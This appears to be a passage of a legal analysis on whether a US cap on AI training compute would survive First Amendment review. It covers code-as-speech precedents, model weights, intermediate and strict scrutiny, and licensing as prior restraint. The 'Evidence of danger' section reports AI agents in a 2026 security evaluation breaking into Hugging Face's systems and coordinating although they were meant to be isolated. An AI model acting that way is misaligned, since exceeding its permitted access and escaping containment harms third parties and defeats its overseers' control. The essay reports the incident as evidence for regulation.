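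On 12 February 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously rejected that argument. They agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but said that anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use a law restricts involves communicating ideas. They thought the comparison with musical scores failed because some programs only carry out a task, whereas a score has no purely functional use. They thought a better comparison was with pilots' navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, more like a compass than a book.

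The judges listed five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code: its technical nature, including whether it is source or object code; how people use it; who is communicating with whom through it; its purpose; and what, if anything, it communicates. They did not explain how to weigh the factors when they conflict.

The judges also did not work through the factors for the gun files, because the complaint contained too few facts. The plaintiffs listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but they did not explain which files the law banned or what those files conveyed. Some were plain texts about federal gun laws, and New Jersey had not restricted those texts. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, but they declined, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of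 their case.

This allows very different readings. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* treats the ruling as clearing the way for such laws. Everytown Law is the litigation arm of a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in court. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for their code. The second reading seems closer to the opinion, since the judges never found the gun files purely functional.

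### Applying the factors to training

The factors give different results for training code, the training run, weights a developer publishes, and weights it keeps on its own servers.

| Factor | Training source code | Training run | Published weights | Private weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Text that programmers write and read | A computation lasting days or months | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly | The same kind of numbers |
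| Use | Engineers run it, edit it and teach from it | It produces weights | People run and fine-tune the model; some study it | The company runs the model for customers; its staff may study it |
| Who communicates with whom | Engineers with one another and with machines | Engineers with machines | The developer with the public, but mostly through machines | The developer with its own machines |
| Purpose | To carry out a method, and often to explain it | To make a capable model | To let others use or examine the model | To provide a service |
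| What it communicates | How the training works | Nothing to an outsider | Disputed | Nothing until the model answers somebody |

Training source code has the strongest claim to being speech. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and refine them as text. They suspect that a company's proprietary algorithm would raise different concerns from an academic's published one, since Bernstein's case drew on academic freedom.

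This conclusion helps a challenger less than it seems to, because a compute cap does not stop anyone from writing, publishing or reading a training program. The Third Circuit asks about the particular use that a law restricts. A compute cap restricts running the program on enough chips for long enough to pass the threshold, and the developer could legally run the same program with a smaller model size.

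The factors count most heavily against the training run. It is a process, its immediate audience is computer chips, and its purpose is to make a product. A challenger would reply that the run carries out human choices. Blackman and Flores (2026) make a similar point about code in general in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear Defense Distributed's case. They cite Justice Barrett's remark in *Moody* that an algorithm may simply implement a person's expressive choice. But she was discussing software that applies a company's own rules to users' posts. A training run also gives a model abilities that nobody chose and that its developer may discover only by testing it.

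A second reply is that the right to publish something includes the right to make it. In *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that the First Amendment protects the act of recording police officers in public, because the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid people to make one. A developer could argue that if a model's weights or answers are speech, a law that stops the developer from training the model restricts that speech, even though the training run itself communicates nothing.

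The recording argument is better than treating the computation itself as speech, but it does not protect every step in making something expressive. A city can, for example, apply its building code to a new printing works. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article defending California's SB 1047, gives the example of a ban on fires in a dry year, which would be constitutional even though it would temporarily stop protesters from burning effigies. The recording argument also helps a challenger only if a court first accepts that what training produces is speech.

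### Weights as instructions to a machine

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights generally aren't speech. He was answering a 2024 public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein starts from what people do with weights, which is to load them into a computer and run the model. He shows the source code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't get any meaning from the numbers by looking at them.

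Rozenshtein does not think weights count as speech just because someone could learn something from them. He quotes Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger* soon after the decision. Kerr observed that the best way to explain a new padlock might be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. If conveying information about itself made code speech, padlocks and everything else that does so would be speech too. Rozenshtein would instead ask whether a piece of code's expressive role outweighs its functional role. He admits that there is no clear dividing line, but he places weights comfortably on the functional side.

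The Lawfare article on SB 1047 adds that nobody writes weights either. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct rather than speech, but accepts that people may have a right to receive a model's answers. A government could use this distinction to defend a law regulating weights while conceding that chatbots produce protected speech.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing a model to a skyscraper. The building may make an aesthetic statement, but that does not mean the First Amendment protects its lift shafts and foundations. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes function and expression harder to separate than in a building. They reply that the model's weights are still instructions to a machine and therefore resemble object code.

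However, they overstate *Bernstein* when they describe the Ninth Circuit as having declined to protect object code. The judges left that question open for lack of evidence. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit later treated object code as speech when one programmer shares it with another. If weights are like object code, it matters who receives them and what the recipient does with them.

The fact that people can't read the numbers doesn't settle the question either. Nobody reads the grooves of a record or the bits of a digital photograph, yet banning records or digital photographs would restrict speech. The Lawfare article relies partly on a test of whether conduct conveys a particular message that an audience would understand. But the Supreme Court held in *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, that expression does not need a narrow, clearly stated message to be protected.

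A better distinction between weights and a record is that a record reproduces a performance someone gave, while weights contain no fixed performance. Developers build general models to produce answers that neither they nor their users have thought of. Defenders of a cap can therefore argue that a model is a tool for making speech. A challenger would have to rely instead on the developer's editorial choices or the users' right to receive answers, which are separate arguments from the claim that code is speech.

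Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code, and that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He thinks this rarely matters for distribution, because most people use models such as ChatGPT through the internet and never need the weights. That answer does not work for a training cap, because people cannot use a model over the internet if its developer was never allowed to train it.

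### Researchers who study and publish weights

A challenger's best reply about the weights themselves is that researchers learn from them and publish them so that others can too. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues found where a small language model stored certain facts. By changing the weights in one layer, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The following year, EleutherAI, a research group, released a family of models called Pythia to help people study how training changes a model. It published the finished weights along with copies saved at 154 points during training.

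Scientists who do this are communicating with other scientists, much as Bernstein wanted to. Someone who downloads the Pythia weights can repeat an experiment, find an error in it or test a different explanation, which a written description of the model would not allow. The Lawfare article notes that leading experts needed months and a great deal of computation even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. That shows how hard weights are to read, but a challenger could cite the same work as evidence that people can learn from them, just as astronomers learn from telescope data that they need software to interpret.

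Kerr's padlock analogy is a serious answer to this. Locksmiths also learn from taking locks apart, and scientists learn from studying viruses, but a legislature can restrict both locks and viruses. Rozenshtein considers a similar objection, that weights may deserve protection as scientific data, and replies that their main use is still to run a model. That is surely right for a popular model, which far more people run than study.

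The outcome could depend on which test a court applies. Rozenshtein's test compares the expressive and functional roles of code, and the weights of a popular model would probably fail it. The Third Circuit firmly excluded only code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. That does not describe weights that a laboratory publishes with documentation so that others can study them, so a well-prepared plaintiff might establish First Amendment coverage even if most people who download the weights only want to use a chatbot. The plaintiff would need evidence, which the gun company's complaint lacked, of who downloads the weights, what they study, and what they have learned that they could not have learned from a paper.

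The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. Even if that is correct, it would not establish a right to train models of any size. The largest Pythia model has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than one four-hundredth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A researcher could publish a new model of that size every day without exceeding the compute limit.

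The bill's ban on modifying covered systems is much harder to defend against a challenge from researchers. Scientists often test what part of a model does by changing it, as Meng and Bau's group did. The ban would forbid fine-tuning Llama 3.1, and apparently also running the same experiment on it. A judge could treat a large training run as industrial conduct and still see this experiment as close to Bernstein's work.

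Companies that keep their weights secret have a weaker claim. They aren't using the weights to communicate with anyone, and publishing research about a model is different from publishing the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their newest models secret, so an argument about code would help them least, even though they have the most to lose from a cap. Some opponents of regulation don't rely on that argument. Barthold rests his case on editors' and readers' rights, and Dean Ball dismissed "code is speech" as "copium", meaning a comforting delusion, in a passage Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

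### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to review the Third Circuit's decision. They argue in their petition, No. 26-184, that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. Under *Junger*, a court considers what a program does only after accepting that the program is covered. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court can end the case because of what the program does, before the government has to justify anything. Blackman and Flores point to incitement and threats as a comparison, since courts analyse both as speech before deciding whether the government may punish them, even though both can cause harm.

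They also cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that writing and sharing code is protected speech and that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed. But the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied, so the court did not need to decide the point.

The Third Circuit rejected the reasoning in *Junger* by name, but the disagreement may matter less in practice than the petition suggests. Junger had written source code to teach people how computers work, and he could probably have satisfied all five factors. The two approaches are more likely to produce different results when a file has obvious practical uses and its owner has given little evidence of any other use.

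On 27 February 2026, a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's factors, calling its approach persuasive. The judge refused temporary relief to CTRLPew, another company challenging restrictions on gun files, because its pleadings lacked the necessary facts. The company and its fellow plaintiffs have since filed CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against officials from California and San Francisco. Their case could let a court apply the factors to fuller evidence.

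This may make the justices reluctant to take the New Jersey case. Blackman and Flores call it an unusually clean case for settling the question. But the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), a press release from one of the petitioners, attributed the dismissal largely to legal technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. The petition also raises a dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas. If the Court took up only that question and ruled for the company, it might set aside the Third Circuit's decision without addressing code.

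On 18 September, New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court requested a response six days later, which usually means that at least one justice wanted to hear the other side before voting. New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. The docket showed no later order as of 2 December, and the justices will probably not consider the petition before January. They reject most petitions, including most of those for which they request a response.

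If the Court adopted the rule in *Junger*, people who publish weights could more easily begin a challenge, because they could argue that weights communicate information without first proving how often anyone uses them that way. The rule would help a developer challenging a cap on training runs less. Blackman and Flores themselves use "communication to human beings" as the dividing line, and a training run sends instructions to chips.

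## Whether a cap would survive if the First Amendment applied

If a court holds that the First Amendment covers training, the government can still try to justify the cap. How strong its justification must be depends partly on whether the court sees the cap as a safety rule that happens to affect some speakers or as a burden on speakers in particular. The Supreme Court has decided cases of both kinds.

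### A tax on ink and a closed bookshop

Minnesota used to tax the paper and ink used in periodicals, but it exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publisher used each year. *Supreme Court Finds First Amendment a Barrier to Taxation of the Press*, a note in the Tulane Law Review, reports that about 97 per cent of the state's papers paid nothing in 1974 and 1975. One company, which published two Minneapolis newspapers, paid roughly two-thirds of the $1.8 million the state collected.

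The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), even though it found no sign that the legislature wanted to punish newspapers. The Court reasoned that a legislature can raise a special tax on the press more easily than a general tax, which every business would resist, and that the threat of an increase might make editors cautious. It also objected to the exemption because it left only a handful of publishers to pay the tax.

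A developer would compare compute with ink, since both are inputs to something people read. The 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill exempts small users, much as the $100,000 exemption in Minnesota's ink and paper tax did. The few companies above the threshold mostly make language models.

The comparison fails because the two burdens have different purposes. Minnesota taxed ink only to raise revenue, which it could have done by taxing businesses generally. The Court left room for different treatment if some special characteristic of the press justified it, but ink has no such characteristic, because using more of it isn't dangerous. The bill's sponsors, by contrast, set a compute threshold because models trained with more computation can generally do more, including more harm.

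*Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) helps the government more. An undercover deputy sheriff had seen customers of a New York adult bookshop having sex and soliciting for prostitution on the premises. State law allowed a court to close such a building for a year, but New York's highest court refused, reasoning that an order against the sexual activity could have stopped it without stopping the sale of books. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the owners could no more use the First Amendment against this law than against a fire code. It said judges must still examine a law more closely when the punished conduct is itself significantly expressive, or when the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did.

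A compute cap resembles the closure order in *Arcara* in its purpose and the ink tax in its effect. Its sponsors want to prevent dangerous machines, just as New York wanted to prevent prostitution. But prostitution had nothing to do with making or selling books, and the bookstore's owners could have reopened at another address. Training is how a developer makes its product, and under a national cap the developer could not move that training elsewhere in the country. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from March 2026, is closer to *Arcara* because data centres also process payrolls, medical records and much else.

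If the First Amendment covers training, the ink tax is the closer precedent for the Sanders–Casar threshold. The cap would not necessarily fail as the tax did, because the government has the special justification that Minnesota lacked. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

### The O'Brien test

The usual form of that test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the draft-card case. The law must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression, and the law must restrict expression no more than the interest requires.

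The first part adds little for a federal cap, since a law that Congress had no power to pass would be invalid anyway. On the second, few would deny that the government has an important interest in preventing biological attacks, the sabotage of computer networks or the loss of human control over a powerful system, so the argument would be about whether a limit at 10²⁵ operations furthers that interest.

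The third part of the *O'Brien* test also favours the government. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, uses *O'Brien* to distinguish what AI systems communicate from what they do. A self-driving car exchanges messages with maps and sensors, but a speed limit regulates how fast it travels. A compute threshold is likewise based on the number of operations, and a developer can't get below it by changing the opinions its model expresses.

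A challenger might argue that the hidden motive for a cap was hostility towards the owners of AI companies. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". One such owner, Elon Musk, also owns a social network. But in *O'Brien* the Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law because of Congress's supposed purpose. Whatever hostility the press release's phrase shows towards the owners, it also expresses a fear of losing control of machines. xAI had a weaker version of this argument in its suit against a Californian disclosure law. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the judge discounted remarks about biased training data because they came from a supporter's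 testimony rather than from a legislator.

The fourth part is less strict than it sounds. In *Ward*, the Central Park music case, the Court required only that the rule help the government achieve its aim more effectively and not burden speech substantially more than necessary.

### What the TikTok ruling adds

Congress passed a law in 2024 that effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), although the justices didn't agree on all the reasons.

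In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court faced the same uncertainty that a training cap would raise, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all. The Court cited both exceptions from *Arcara*, acknowledged that it had no clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but disproportionately burden speakers, and assumed that the First Amendment applied. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it plainly did. A judge reviewing a training cap could make the same assumption and uphold the law without deciding whether training is speech.

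The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the law depended on who controlled TikTok, so ByteDance could not have escaped the ban by showing different videos. The government also wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to content. The Court thought TikTok's size and exposure to a foreign adversary justified naming one company in the law. This reasoning helps a government that defends a compute limit, and so does the Court's treatment of the government's second reason, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The justices did not decide whether that reason concerned content, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The sponsors of a cap could therefore worry about AI propaganda as well as AI weapons without necessarily subjecting the whole law to strict scrutiny.

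TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, especially about national security, where evidence is hard to obtain. The government needed a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence, but did not have to show that China had already misused TikTok's data.

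The company also proposed disclosure rules, restrictions on data sharing, and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government. The Court held that Congress had latitude to choose a stronger measure.

Several features of *TikTok* still weigh against treating it as a decision in favour of training caps. The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. They deferred to a judgement about a foreign adversary, whereas most developers under a cap would be American companies. They also described the law as a conditional ban, since TikTok could continue once ByteDance had sold it. A developer cannot end the Sanders–Casar pause, because that depends on the government.

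### Age checks in Texas

The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny again five months later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The law referred to content, and adults have a right to see most of this material. But six justices reasoned that Texas was exercising its power to keep the material from children, who have no right to it, and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

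A government could argue by analogy that Congress may forbid AI systems to attack computer networks, and that a cap on training only incidentally burdens a large model's other uses. But the burden would be larger than in the Texas case, where an adult could show identification and then read everything on the site. A developer would have no comparable way to train during the pause.

*Paxton* may matter more for its description of strict scrutiny. The majority wanted that test to remain almost always fatal to laws that directly target protected speech, and did not want to weaken it by applying it to ordinary regulation. Judges who follow that approach have a reason to apply the milder test to a law they think is sensible. The choice of test could therefore decide much of a case about a training cap.

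### How well the threshold fits the danger

Even the milder test requires a reasonable fit between the rule and the danger, and the 10²⁵ threshold is wrong in both directions.

The cap forbids some training runs that would create little new danger. A company that trained a model like Llama 3.1 from scratch during the pause would commit an offence, though anyone can already download the original. The ban on modification fits the cap's safety purpose even less well, since it would stop a developer from fine-tuning a covered model to refuse more requests for help with weapons, and a judge would reasonably ask how that protects anyone.

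The threshold also doesn't cover dangerous capabilities that developers can reach with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. R1's base model activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a fixed threshold would, after two years, allow models that would have needed eight times the permitted compute at the start. A model can also do better by working longer on each answer, which uses no training compute.

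Of these two errors, the harmless runs would matter more in court, because under the test a law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The R1 example would not by itself invalidate the cap, though it would weaken the claim that the cap makes people much safer. A government may deal with part of a problem, and the justices in *TikTok* rejected the complaint that other apps collected just as much data.

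The government would reply that a workable rule needs a number a regulator can check before a run begins. In *Ward*, the Court judged the rule by its relation to the overall problem rather than by its effect in a single case. Under that approach, a developer could not win just by showing that its own model was safe if the government could show that large runs as a group were dangerous and that nobody could reliably identify the safe ones in advance. The bill would also let the secretary correct the threshold each year, but the rule fits the problem least well during the pause, before the new department is fully working.

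### Narrower versions of the cap

A higher threshold would exempt many of the harmless runs. S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill on federal testing, covers systems that used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, it also lets the secretary of energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. A cap at that level would allow a run the size of Llama 3.1's but stop one as large as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. However, even more dangerous models might fit under the higher cap.

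A capability trigger would take effect only when tests showed that a model could do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network without help. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they could test each copy and stop if it had the ability. In principle, this fits the danger much better than counting operations. But the tests might miss an ability, so Westover and Sheffield's doubts about judging a model's danger apply fully here.

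The simplest repair would be to put an end date on the pause. Congress could give the department twelve months to write its rules and require a new vote for any extension. The TikTok law gave ByteDance 270 days and allowed the president one extension of up to 90 more. A fixed period would limit how much expression the cap prevented, though it would not improve the choice of 10²⁵.

Challengers could point to even milder measures, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. These guidelines would be less restrictive than a cap, but companies could ignore them, and they would not affect training.

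Under intermediate scrutiny, the government doesn't have to adopt any of these alternatives, but it probably has to show that it took them seriously. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was content-neutral, but the state had not seriously tried milder measures used elsewhere, such as laws against blocking the entrance. In the TikTok case, the Court distinguished *McCullen* because the government had not ignored alternatives already proven effective. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, emphasised the years officials had spent negotiating with the company.

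*McCullen* is more a reason for Congress not to rush a training cap than a bar to enacting one. No country has yet found a milder rule that reliably contains the most capable models, so Congress would not be ignoring a proven solution. But it should explain in the legislative record why a higher threshold or an end date would not be enough, and it is hard to think of a convincing reason for leaving out an end date.

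### Evidence of danger

Two rulings in a dispute over cable television are the closest guide to the evidence a court would want. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny but sent the case back because the government had not yet shown that the threat was real. The parties spent 18 months gathering evidence, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The Court deferred to Congress's predictions but still required the government to support them with evidence.

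A government defending a cap would have to support the claims that advanced AI systems can cause serious harm, that more training compute makes that harm more likely, and that controls on finished models are inadequate.

The incidents of 2026 best support the first claim. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack makes Barthold's complaint that the danger is too speculative harder to maintain, at least for cyberattacks. But a break-in is still far less serious than the destruction of humanity, and the government would do better to base its case on the risk of cyberattacks.

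The same incident gives some support to the claim about controls, because the agents attacked during a test and a law that restricted only public release would not have prevented it. A challenger would answer that tighter security around the test might have prevented it without forbidding anyone to train a model. The break-in can't show that danger begins at 10²⁵ operations of compute, because it is evidence only about particular agents with particular tools. The government would need to compare models of different sizes, and it may have to demand unpublished figures from developers to do so.

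Developers' own warnings would help fill the gap. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that companies are releasing increasingly powerful models that they admit they may not be able to control. Such statements are credible because the speakers know the systems and have a commercial interest in reassuring people. If one of those companies sued, the government could normally use its executives' public statements against it. A developer whose chief executive had called for a legal power to block some training runs, as Amodei has, could hardly argue that every such power is unreasonable.

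The warnings are limited as evidence because they mostly concern future systems, and a challenger could say that predictions of immense power also attract investors. Amodei, for one, opposes a general pause. A court would give more weight to test results, preferably public ones. In *TikTok*, the justices decided the case on the public record without considering classified evidence that the government had filed, and Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. Officials who relied on classified tests of AI models would therefore need enough public evidence to support the law by itself.

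With such a record, a time-limited pause on new training runs would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, even if its threshold were rough. An open-ended pause would be less likely to survive, and the ban on fine-tuning existing models seems most likely to fail.

### If strict scrutiny applied

A court might apply strict scrutiny if it concluded that the threshold was a disguised way to target language models for the content of their output, or if it accepted Paradis's argument about singling out a medium. Strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, so the availability of the milder versions would then count heavily against the cap.

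The government would also need stronger evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Psychologists had found some correlation between the games and aggression, but the Court held that the state had to prove the games caused harm and that ambiguous proof was not enough. Much of the evidence about the danger from future AI models is also ambiguous. Experts disagree about how large the danger is, and no one can run a controlled experiment on the worst outcomes.

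National-security laws have occasionally survived strict scrutiny. Before the TikTok case reached the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit (2024) assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. It found compelling interests in protecting Americans' data and preventing covert manipulation, and it rejected TikTok's proposed security agreement as a substitute for divestiture. But that court could examine years of failed negotiations. In *Paxton*, the majority counted only one earlier Supreme Court decision in which a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it, a 2010 case about material support for foreign terrorist organisations.

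The present Sanders–Casar pause would probably not survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but a rule that forbids training a model equivalent to one anyone can already download is not the least restrictive way to serve it. Exempting such models, raising the threshold and setting an end date would each restrict less expression with little apparent loss of safety. The government would have its best chance with a short pause limited to training runs larger than any yet completed, because it could argue that nobody knows how to test for the danger in advance. It would still need expert testimony that a sceptical judge found credible.

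### Bans on persuasive or political models

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to avoid if the law defined forbidden models by the words they produce. Suppose a legislature banned training any model that could change voters' minds more effectively than a human campaigner. The developer could comply simply by changing the model's speech to make it less persuasive about politics. In *TikTok*, the Court took the company's inability to escape the ban by changing its speech as a sign that the law was neutral.

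Describing persuasion as a dangerous capability would not resolve the First Amendment problem. FIRE gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to persuade a senator to vote against a bill. The agent might choose the arguments, send the messages and answer the senator's staff without further instructions, but it would still be engaged in political speech. If a user instead tells an agent to drive to Philadelphia, the task is transport, even if the car exchanges many messages on the way. By the same reasoning, a legislature could more easily forbid models that break into networks than models that persuade people.

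Safety tests can raise First Amendment problems even when the law sounds neutral. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California law that required online services to report on risks to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it under strict scrutiny, partly because companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. A capability trigger that tested whether a model could disable a power station would avoid that problem, but one that tested whether its political answers were manipulative would require an official to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

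The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence comes close to this line. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the definition includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". That would cover a model able to seize military computers, and in that case the ban would concern an act. But persuading people that a government is corrupt can also undermine it, and the First Amendment protects that persuasion. A court could save the provision by reading "undermining" to mean force, sabotage or something similar, and Congress could avoid the dispute by writing that limit into the bill.

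## Training licences and limits on publishing research as prior restraints

After the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ended, a company would need government authorisation both to develop and to release a qualifying model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If the First Amendment covers training, a developer could challenge the authorisation requirement itself as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official approval before expression. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to penalties imposed after publication.

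### Why permission is a separate problem

Until 1695, English printers needed official approval before they published. American courts have treated the First Amendment as a rejection of that system since at least *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close scandalous newspapers. Someone who publishes first and faces trial later gets a hearing, and the public can read the work in the meantime. A licensing official can suppress a work by doing nothing. He also has reason to be cautious, because people will blame him for approving a harmful work but will rarely hear about a harmless one he held back.

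A legislature regulating AI may want that caution, so it matters whether the rule against prior restraints applies. The rule doesn't apply to licences and permits in general, such as those that electricians, reactor operators and builders need.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court considered an Ohio city's law that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the pavement. The Court allowed a newspaper to challenge the law without first applying for a permit, because the law was closely connected to expression and gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion. It contrasted this law with building permit requirements, which officials can rarely use for censorship.

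A training licence falls between the two. The department can't object to a model's answers before the model exists, but it knows who is applying. An official who disliked Grok's politics could leave xAI's application unanswered. The Court in *Lakewood* was also concerned that newspapers had to renew their permits, since an official could punish a newspaper for this year's editorials when it applied again next year. The few companies that train the largest models would likewise have to apply again for each new model.

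### Film censors and park permits

In 1962, Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state agreed that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor they refused had to sue with no assurance of a quick ruling. In one earlier Maryland case, the trial court alone had taken four months.

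*Freedman* requires a censor to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must then rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.

The rule for content-neutral permits is looser. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and campaigners for legalising marijuana argued that the city had to provide *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously disagreed, because park officials weren't judging what anyone would say. Such a permit system needs only standards definite enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. Chicago listed 13 grounds for refusal, including an unreasonable danger to health or safety. It also had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal.

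The sponsors promise "clear rules and model review processes" in their press release in the Orlando Advocate, but the department would have to write them. A rule against unreasonable danger to public safety resembles one of Chicago's grounds for refusing a permit, but park officials know much more about what makes a rally dangerous than anyone knows about what makes a training run dangerous. To satisfy *Thomas*, the department would probably need to specify the security measures, tests and stopping conditions an applicant must have in place.

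The argument for applying the looser rule is stronger for the training licence than for the later deployment approval. Before a training run, the department would mostly examine computing plans and security, whereas before deployment it could question the model and read the answers. Mark and Scher accept that tests for biological-weapons instructions would probably require officials to judge text by its content, and so might face strict scrutiny.

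Courts have also used an intermediate approach for businesses that sell expression. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion required a deadline for the licensing decision and prompt judicial review. It did not require the city to go to court after refusing a licence, reasoning that a business has a strong incentive to sue. An AI developer with a billion-dollar computing centre would have the same incentive.

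### An application that nobody answers

Suppose the pause has ended, and on 1 March 2028 a developer applies to start a training run on 1 June. The department doesn't reply. The developer's legal position depends on which rule applies.

The Supreme Court has set no standard deadline for *Freedman* cases, but in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) it gave customs officials 14 days to go to court over seized pictures and the trial court 60 days to decide. The timeline below uses those limits in the *Freedman* column and Chicago's 28-day limit in the *Thomas* column. The last column assumes that the department's rules contain no deadline.

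| Date in 2028 | *Freedman* safeguards | *Thomas*, with Chicago's deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The department must approve the run or ask a court to forbid it | The developer waits | The developer waits |
| 29 March | If the department has sued, it must be ready to prove its case | The department must decide and give reasons | The developer waits |
| 14 May | The trial court must rule | A developer with a refusal can already be in court | The developer waits |
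| 1 June | The run starts unless the government has won | The run starts if the department has approved it | The developer misses its start date and sues over the delay |
| 31 July | | | The government's first formal answer to the lawsuit falls due |

In the last case, the developer would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. The D.C. Circuit has said that a reasonable time usually means weeks or months, not years. Even if the developer won, the court would normally order the department only to make a decision, and the department could then refuse the licence. If the developer had rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and had no other use for them, it would pay $4.8 million a day while it waited.

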